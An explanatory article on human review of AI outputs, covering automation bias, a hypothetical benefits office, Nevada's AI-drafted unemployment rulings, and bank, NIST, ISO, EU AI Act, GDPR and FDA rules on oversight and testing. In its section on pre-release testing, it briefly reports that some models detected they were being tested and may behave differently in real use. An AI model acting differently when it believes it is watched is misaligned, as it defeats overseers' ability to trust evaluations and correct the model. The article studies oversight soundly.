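# Human review of AI outputs for accuracy, bias and policy compliance

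## What reviewing AI outputs means and what it is meant to catch

Human review of AI outputs is a safeguard in which a person examines what an AI system has produced, and can change or reject it, before it takes effect. An output is whatever a model returns for one request, such as a credit score, a recommended treatment or a drafted letter. Hospitals, banks and welfare agencies use such systems, and some laws now require a person to oversee them. When asked what happens if the system is wrong, organisations usually point to review by staff. Testing, filtering and review together form output-level risk management, in which the organisation controls risk by checking what the model produces, without addressing what the system is able to do.

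The idea is older than present-day AI. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase "human in the loop" has several origins that have since merged. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorised a consequential act, and in machine learning, people labelled data and corrected outputs so developers could train the model further. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that writers now use the phrase mainly to make a system sound safe and barely examine what the person does.

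### The benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, a model reads each claim and drafts a decision with reasons. It drafts 10,000 decisions a month, and 4% of them grant a benefit that should be refused or refuse one that should be granted. A caseworker signs every decision before it goes out.

The office is invented, but Nevada has built something similar. In March 2026 the state's employment agency was preparing to use a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits, The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool checks the documents and evidence from the appeal hearing against Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which a referee (the state employee who hears the appeal) must sign. Officials told the newspaper that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person working without it needs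 between ten minutes and several hours. Review then adds 10 to 30 minutes. At that pace the imaginary office would spend about 1,700 to 5,000 hours a month on review. That is enough full-time work for about 11 to 33 caseworkers, so a manager might want them to go faster.

In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission that predates the rollout, the agency described the tool as "human-in-the-loop" by design and said that referees keep full authority over every decision. The submission reports turnaround times up to 75% shorter but gives no figure for how often referees changed a draft.

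### Three ways for an output to be wrong

An accuracy error is an output that is false or that recommends the wrong decision. In the benefits office, the model might misread a claimant's last payslip and draft a refusal even though she qualifies. Nevada's testers found that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law, an error the agency's director says his staff have since fixed.

Bias is a systematic difference in outputs or errors between groups of people that is judged unfair. Suppose a model gets 8% of decisions wrong for claimants who write in a second language and 3% wrong for everyone else. If the first group makes up a fifth of all claimants, the overall error rate is 4%, which does not reveal the difference. A caseworker reviewing one file can notice that a refusal is mistaken, but the pattern appears only when somebody compares the groups. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye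 on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places the monitoring of group fairness in longer-term oversight, which uses data from many decisions.

A policy violation is an output that breaks a law, a contract or an organisation's own rules. The letter can give the correct decision and still break the office's privacy rules if it explains that decision by quoting the medical history of the claimant's former husband. Nevada's statewide policy on agencies' use of AI, for example, forbids using personal data without anonymising it. A reviewer who knows the benefit rules thoroughly but the privacy rules only vaguely will catch errors in the decision but miss privacy violations.

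### The usual sequence of checks

Before release, the provider (the organisation that builds the system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it) runs the model on cases with known answers. Nevada used old appeals, and its contract with Google required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers had to judge nine rulings in ten correct. This kind of test gives an error rate, which people who later review individual letters don't have. But the cases are old and the setting is artificial. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, points out that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. A test from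 March also cannot show how the model handles benefit rules that change in July.

Once the system is running, each output passes through an automatic filter. In the benefits office, this might be software that blocks a letter with a missing date, an insulting phrase or somebody else's social security number. Developers of general-purpose models increasingly filter both inputs and outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though people who try to defeat these safeguards still succeed at a high rate. A filter applies the same checks to all 10,000 letters, but it stops only the kinds of fault it was built to stop. A courteous, complete, correctly formatted letter with the wrong income in it will usually pass. An office can use a second AI model to compare the letter with the file, but that model also makes errors, which the office has to take into account.

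The caseworker's review comes next. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers this potentially the most consequential point for oversight, because somebody can still intervene before any harm occurs. The caseworker also has access to facts that neither the test nor the filter had. She can phone the claimant, or recognise an employer that went bankrupt last spring. She can decide that a rule fits an unusual household badly and ask a supervisor about it. But she lacks a view across cases, and cannot tell from forty letters a day whether the model's error rate has risen from 4% to 6%.

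After the letter goes out and the decision takes effect, new information comes back through complaints, appeals and court rulings. Monitoring means collecting and using this information. Rao and colleagues divide it into six categories, including functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and compliance (whether it follows the relevant regulations and directives). Monitoring is the only stage that can reveal drift, a gradual change in performance as conditions come to differ from those in the data used to build the model. It is also well placed to reveal bias, but anything it finds comes too late for letters already sent. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that Nevada planned a committee to check for bias and hallucinations (invented material that the model presents as fact), which would meet weekly while engineers tuned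 the model and quarterly once it was live. With quarterly meetings, the imaginary office would issue 30,000 decisions between meetings. Complaints also give a lopsided picture of errors, since a person who wrongly receives a benefit has little reason to appeal.

### In the loop, on the loop, and how much to review

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates them most clearly, by what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the output has no effect until somebody approves it, whereas with a human on the loop, the system carries on while the person watches and can step in. A caseworker in a benefits office is in the loop if letters wait for her signature and on the loop if they go out at five o'clock unless she stops them, though her screen could look exactly the same in both cases.

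Under this definition, a compulsory signature puts the caseworker in the loop even if she signs without reading, because the term describes how the office has arranged the process, not whether anyone pays attention. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect the public better than a perfunctory one in it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but typically turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while watching from outside depends on vigilance that typically fades. AI agents carry out long series of actions, so approving each step may not be possible.

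Organisations also choose how many outputs a person reviews. Many lack the resources to review them all, so they review a sample. A random sample of 200 of the month's 10,000 letters would contain about eight of the 400 wrong ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but it would not help the other 392 claimants who received wrong letters. As the EDPS notes, sample review usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and it can miss errors that affect a small group unless the office designs the sample to include that group.

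The other way to save reviewers' time is to review only flagged cases. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from clinical trials, where a system processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on the ones it cannot classify. A benefits system could likewise pass on cases where a claimant's declared income conflicts with the tax record. Reviewers then spend their time on the cases that appear difficult, but they rely on the system to identify those cases, so they don't see errors that the model makes with high confidence. The EDPS warns that systems often cannot reliably identify their own hard cases, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing the case over.

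At the benefits office, someone must sign every letter before it goes out, not just a sample or those flagged for review. On paper, this is about the strictest form of review available, and the problems of sampling and flagging cannot explain any error that gets through.

### Automation bias

Such errors can be explained by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even against other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its two usual forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine that is wrong, as when a caseworker signs a draft refusal that the payslips in the file contradict. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Nevada's tool made this kind of error possible during testing, when it failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal.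 A referee who relied on such a draft would have had no prompt to check the documents it left out.

Psychologists developed the concept of automation bias in aviation, where computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. They defined the problem as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information.

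In an experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, students missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and followed the aid when it was wrong. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and were told that it could fail but that the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one never did.

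The participants were undergraduates doing a simplified task, not trained caseworkers reviewing files, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The students thought the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was really 94%, and still followed its bad instructions, so a warning that the system makes mistakes may not be much protection. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for those without it. A person with a machine can therefore outperform a person alone while still being poor at catching the machine's mistakes.

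### The assumption behind the signature

An office that relies on review assumes that the caseworker who signs a letter has compared the draft with the facts and would have changed it if it were wrong. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, says this requires the reviewer to have a practical way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the authority to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the job. Those intentions can be hard to sustain under a target for letters per hour.

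Baum and Laux add that a reviewer offers an independent check if she could have reached her judgement without the system, but loses much of that independence if her picture of the case comes from the system. Nevada's referees hear the parties themselves, so they can compare the draft with what they heard. The caseworker in the imaginary office may know the claimant only through the model's summary, unless she opens the file.

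Whether the check works depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects. The false-correction rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes, which matters because 9,600 of the 10,000 drafts are already correct. The office's records will show 10,000 signatures a month whatever the two rates are, even if nobody opens the files.

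## Standards and laws that rely on a human reviewer

Rules that call for human review differ in whether a person has to examine the model or each of its outputs, and in how much evidence a regulator can demand. A log of 10,000 reviewer signatures would satisfy some of them but not others. Several require the reviewer to have qualities such as competence or authority, but none of the main rules sets a minimum detection rate.

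### US bank guidance

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The guidance dealt with models that score borrowers, value securities or calculate how much capital a bank needs. It traced model risk mainly to errors in a model and to banks using a sound model for something it does not fit, such as a new product or a changed market.

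The bank's main check on a model was validation, which the OCC (2011) divided into three parts. An evaluation of conceptual soundness examines the model's design and assumptions. Ongoing monitoring tracks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what later happened. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default within two years, the bank can count the defaults at the end of that period. The benefits office can't check its decisions this way, because no later event shows that a claimant was entitled to a benefit she did not get, unless she appeals and wins.

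The regulators also wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They thought this depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when challengers work separately from the developers and when pay and culture support their work. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and senior managers' support. Challengers examine the model itself and may never see an individual loan application.

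The regulators were less confident about people who use a model in their daily work, as the caseworker does. They wrote that users can give valuable feedback but tend to question only the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. A loan officer with a sales target has little reason to complain about a credit score that is too high. The regulators therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

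On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this text with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps validation, outcomes analysis and effective challenge. The agencies still encourage feedback from users, but their discussion of model use no longer warns about users' motives. Banks that buy a model should still validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

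The new guidance is not enforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives a slightly narrower assurance that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's version explains that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for having no independent challengers, but can act if their absence leads to unsafe lending.

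The guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The 2011 definition already fitted such systems poorly because it covered only methods that produce quantitative estimates. The guidance covers a bank's credit score but not a language model that drafts the letter refusing the loan. The agencies leave the bank to work out suitable controls for the letter-writing model from its own risk management practices.

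The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. In August, the software vendor CIMCON wrote that there was no published timeline. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that examiners already ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative AI and agents.

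### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and ISO

Outside banking, American organisations can use NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation tests whether its system is valid, reliable, safe and fair, and documents the results, but NIST sets no pass mark. The organisation should also define who does what in overseeing the system, then assess and document the arrangement. NIST says some systems may not need a reviewer, and gives video compression as an example.

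In an appendix on how people and AI systems interact, NIST wrote that further study is needed on the extent to which people have the power and incentive to challenge AI outputs. It suggested collecting data on how often people overrule a system and why.

NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024, with twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. One of the risks is "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. Another is "human-AI configuration", which covers automation bias and its opposite, an unjustified aversion to the system's outputs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This could affect the passages on bias, but it has no obvious bearing on those about reviewers.

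ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The organisation has to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society, and justify which of the standard's controls it adopts or leaves out. The guidance on those controls mentions reviewers who check outputs and have authority to override them as one of several ways to provide oversight.

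A certificate applies to the management system, not to any particular model. The benefits office could earn one even if its model got 4% of claims wrong and its caseworkers missed most of the errors, as long as it had assessed and accepted those risks and followed its own procedures.

### What the EU AI Act requires of the model

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

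Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so at least the caseworker's employer should learn how often the model is wrong.

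Much depends on the word "appropriate". Legislators named no acceptable error rate and, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, gave no specific guidance on what kind or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable. Discrimination law may settle whether the benefits model's higher error rate for claimants who write in a second language is tolerable, but the AI Act contains no figure that would. (New York City's hiring law, which requires a yearly bias audit and no overseer, relies on measurement instead.)

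Detecting bias can require data on ethnicity, health or other sensitive matters, which European data protection law restricts. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. An amendment in 2026 extended this permission, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment still limits the processing to what is strictly necessary, and it does not require bias detection.

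Many providers build on a model that another company made. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's AI developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for hiring software. In their example, a general-purpose language model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps produce a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The company that assembles the hiring software is responsible for compliance, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then also knows less about the system, and its recruiters may struggle to oversee it meaningfully.

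### What the Act requires of the overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under its fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
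- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The caseworker can already override a draft by not signing it. To interpret it correctly, she would need to see which facts and rules led to the drafted refusal. To understand the model's limitations, she would need something like the provider's test results. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

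Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. But the Act sets no minimum time for examining an output and no maximum number of outputs per day. Legislators assumed that a competent person who is able to intervene will do so when needed.

Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust an AI system more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop is "not feasible in all cases" as a corrective. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the final AI Act, don't include that explicit warning, but the Act keeps the duty to enable awareness of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and they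 find it odd that the Act names only this one when reviewers are probably prone to others.

They also see a mismatch between the provider's duty and its control. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and accountability for results, and the provider cannot control all of these. For example, a software company could put a warning on every page of the benefits system but have no say over the office's target for letters per hour.

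Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they have told overseers that the bias exists. A similar warning did little to help the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

Such measures can go too far. A provider anxious to comply might design the system to warn that its outputs may be wrong, and reviewers might then reject too many good ones. At the benefits office, each percentage-point rise in the false-correction rate would add 96 wrong decisions a month. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep people in charge of decisions.

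### Postponed dates and missing standards

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys.

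According to Orrick, a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A European benefits agency that bought its model in 2026 and left it largely unchanged could therefore use it for almost four years before the requirements applied.

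A shortage of technical standards contributed to the delay. The Act leaves much of the practical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requested from the European standards bodies in 2023. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. When Laux and Ruschemeier published their article in July 2025, the standards that might explain how to raise awareness of automation bias had not appeared. A year later, Orrick still described technical standards as a major challenge in implementing the Act. The amendment requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law, so that companies can follow one set.

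### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a typical example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

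The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, because a decision in which a person takes a real part falls outside the article and its safeguards. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On that reading, a decision is still solely automated if a caseworker signs the draft unread. To prove this, though, a claimant would need evidence of how the caseworker handled the draft, which the signature does not provide.

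In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to meet her payment obligations, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

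The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

After this ruling, a court has to consider both whether a human reviews the output and how much the output influences what the reviewer does. If caseworkers signed 99% of the model's drafts unchanged, a court might conclude that the draft is the decision, although this would stretch the ruling, which concerned one company that calculated a score and another that acted on it. The 99% would also be hard to interpret. Because 96% of the drafts are correct, a perfect reviewer would sign 96% unchanged, while one who never opened a file would sign 100%.

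### Medical software that a clinician can check

In American medical device law, whether a health professional can review software's recommendations helps determine whether the regulator examines the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, so its maker needs no authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional or give her recommendations. Fourth, she must be able to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

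A program that recommends a drug might qualify if it shows the guideline and test results behind the recommendation, but a program that reads scans does not qualify, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its output.

The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. It said software falls under device law if it gives one specific recommendation or supports a time-critical decision, because a clinician might simply follow it (automation bias). The agency relaxed this position in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

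The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to its duties on data and accuracy. Under the American exemption, the clinician's review replaces the FDA's own examination, so it matters more whether that review happens. Yet the legal test depends on what the software allows and what its maker intends, so the software does not become a device just because a busy doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation.

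### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and argued that such policies are based on a mistake. Some of them restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

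Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He cites research in which people working with algorithms judged the quality of the advice poorly and often made things worse when they overrode it. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed or contested tool on the assurance that an official will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

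Green's argument that promising human review does harm depends heavily on the claim that reviewers can't reliably catch errors. If caseworkers caught nine errors in ten, the promise of review would be a good reason to feel safer about the benefits model. The argument is strongest where that promise persuades the agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. If the agency would have bought the tool anyway, even a weak reviewer may prevent some wrong refusals.

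Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could examine that justification before the agency went ahead. Under such a rule, Nevada would have had to show, before using the tool, how often referees correct faulty drafts.

### Replies to the objection

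In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system in the hope of combining the strengths of both, but overlook the new problems that the combination creates. They identify nine roles a person can fill, and correcting errors is only one. Others include keeping a service going when the system breaks down, slowing a process that would otherwise run too fast, and answering for the result.

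Some of the roles concern respect for the people affected. A claimant may want to explain her circumstances to somebody who can understand them, even if the decision stays the same. The GDPR's right to contest a decision also requires a person who can listen and has the power to change the decision. These roles would have value even if reviewers were poor at spotting errors.

This only partly answers Green. An agency that promised accuracy can't use it as a defence, and the other roles also need proper arrangements. A caseworker who signs forty letters a day without speaking to a claimant does little for anyone's dignity. If she has to answer for decisions she had no time to check, she is more a scapegoat than an accountable official. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify which role they intend the reviewer to play, then design the job so that a person can do it.

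Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove. A single wrong decision does not establish it, and for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to say what the unbiased result would have been. A long record of decisions may reveal more, and keeping one is among the measures they borrow from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts. Others include on-screen reminders that the decision-maker is fallible, a slower pace and simpler tasks.

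The two authors propose that the harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias and how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable. A provider could then no longer rely on a printed warning if the research showed that warnings fail. The benefits office could contribute its own evidence by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many the caseworkers correct.

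Green, Laux and Ruschemeier agree that oversight should rest on evidence. Green would require a public agency to produce that evidence before adopting a tool. Laux and Ruschemeier would build the requirement into technical standards, which also cover private companies but leave much of the detail to standards bodies. Neither proposal helps if no affordable form of review can be shown to work.

Some financial regulators doubt that reviewing individual outputs should carry so much weight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. Their view partly resembles the American guidance of 2011, which relied on independent challengers and on oversight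 of a bank's models by its board and senior managers. A bank could take that approach without anyone reading the individual outputs, but it would then depend on testing to find out how often they were wrong.

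## Testing outputs for accuracy

A bank or agency that depends on testing needs cases where someone can establish the right answer without relying on the model. This is fairly easy for a score or a label, such as "grant" or "refuse", and much harder for a letter that explains the decision.

### Scores and labels

To test a model before release, developers need held-out data, meaning cases they didn't use to build it. If the test reuses cases from the building data, the model could score well by reproducing the answers and still do badly on new claims. The known answers also have to be right. When an agency tests on old rulings, as Nevada did, a model that repeats an official's mistake is marked correct.

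Suppose the benefits office tests its model on 1,000 old claims, 600 from people who qualified and 400 from people who did not. A confusion matrix sorts the results into four cells:

| | Model drafts a grant | Model drafts a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant qualifies** | 570 correct grants | 30 wrong refusals |
| **Claimant does not qualify** | 10 wrong grants | 390 correct refusals |

Accuracy is the share of cases in the two correct cells, here 96%. Three-quarters of the errors are wrong refusals of people who qualify. These affect 5% of qualifying claimants (30 of 600) and make up 7% of the drafted refusals that caseworkers review (30 of 420). Accuracy alone is especially misleading when one answer is rare. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags fraud is 99% accurate.

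A reviewer's detection rate and false-correction rate both come from a table with rows for wrong and correct drafts and columns for whether the caseworker changed them.

Many models give a probability as well as a label. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 80% of the claimants it gives an 80% chance of qualifying do qualify. To check this, the office groups its test cases by stated probability and counts how many claimants in each group qualify. If only 65 of 100 claimants in the 80% group qualify, the model is overconfident. Calibration matters when an office sends a case to a senior caseworker whenever the model gives its label a probability below 90%, because that 90% needs to be roughly right. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since a model that gave every claimant a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 claims but useless for telling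 them apart.

Both accuracy and calibration can drift after release, for example if a factory closes and brings in claimants whose work histories differ from those in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch among the ordinary causes of error in both classifiers and language models. Its example is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because the question rarely appears in that form in training data.

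To measure drift, the office has to keep establishing correct answers for new cases, for instance by having someone decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's draft. Monitoring the inputs takes less work. A jump in the share of self-employed claimants, for example, could mean the old test results no longer apply, though it would not show whether the error rate had changed.

### Free text

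Two caseworkers could write different letters about the same claim, and both could be correct. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research software, describes the same difficulty in legal work, where an answer can identify the right doctrine but apply it wrongly, or reach a defensible conclusion but omit an important issue.

A tester can't judge accuracy just by comparing an output with a reference answer. A letter with one wrong digit in the claimant's income is almost identical to the correct letter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that software measures of text similarity showed differences between models up to 28 times smaller than those human evaluators saw.

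The usual way to test a text for accuracy is to split it into small factual claims and check each one against a source. FActScore, a 2023 system, introduced this method. A refusal letter might say that the claimant earned $1,840 in March, that the limit was $1,600 and that a particular regulation sets this limit. A checker can compare the earnings with the payslips and the other two claims with the rules.

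A person or another model can check outputs for accuracy. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) automated the checking for hard questions about law, medicine and academic research. They told the models being tested to cite a source for each factual claim. Their judging system then extracted the claims, searched the web for evidence in up to five rounds per claim, and opened the full text of promising sources, including PDFs. It picked out the most relevant passages and decided whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination. An earlier system, SAFE, read only search engine snippets, so it could miss evidence in a table or a footnote.

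Claim-by-claim checking is less effective at finding omissions. When Nevada's tool missed documents in an appeal, each claim in its draft could still be true, even if a document it missed would have reversed the ruling.

### How reliable model judges are

Fan and colleagues compared their model judge with two postgraduate students, who checked more than 120 claims from ten answers in about ten hours. The students agreed with each other about whether the reference was right on 93.5% of claims, and the judge matched their consensus on 97.0%, so it was about as dependable as a person at confirming references. The students agreed about whether the source supported the claim on 92.5% of claims, but the judge matched their consensus on only 87.9%. The sample was small and came only from the academic questions, so these percentages may not hold for benefit files.

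Legal citations proved harder to check. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), researchers at Princeton planted errors in 1,300 excerpts and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right. GPT-5 also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all five models struggled with the subtler kinds of error. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5 dates from 2025.

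False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. If a model judge caught 90% of the benefits office's 400 wrong drafts and wrongly flagged 10% of the 9,600 correct ones, it would flag 1,320 letters a month, and 960 of them would be correct. That might still help, because caseworkers could concentrate on 1,320 letters instead of 10,000. But the judge would miss 40 wrong letters, and a caseworker who had learned to trust it might sign them quickly.

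### Current rates of false statements

Hallucination rates vary widely among current models. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. Results also depend on how hard the questions are and what the testers count.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a regularly updated test, asks factual questions about fields such as business, health and law. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers right, about 12% wrong, and the other 9% declined or only partly answered. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test cannot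 explain the improvement.

Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate from only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Fable's rate is more than half, while the lowest, for a version of Gemini 4, is 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still do well on this measure by declining to answer most of them, so a buyer needs to see the accuracy figure too.

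Leading models are not fully consistent even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best score was 92.4%. This standard is stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a model that answers a question correctly on nine attempts out of ten does not meet it. It is relevant to an office that handles the same kind of claim thousands of times.

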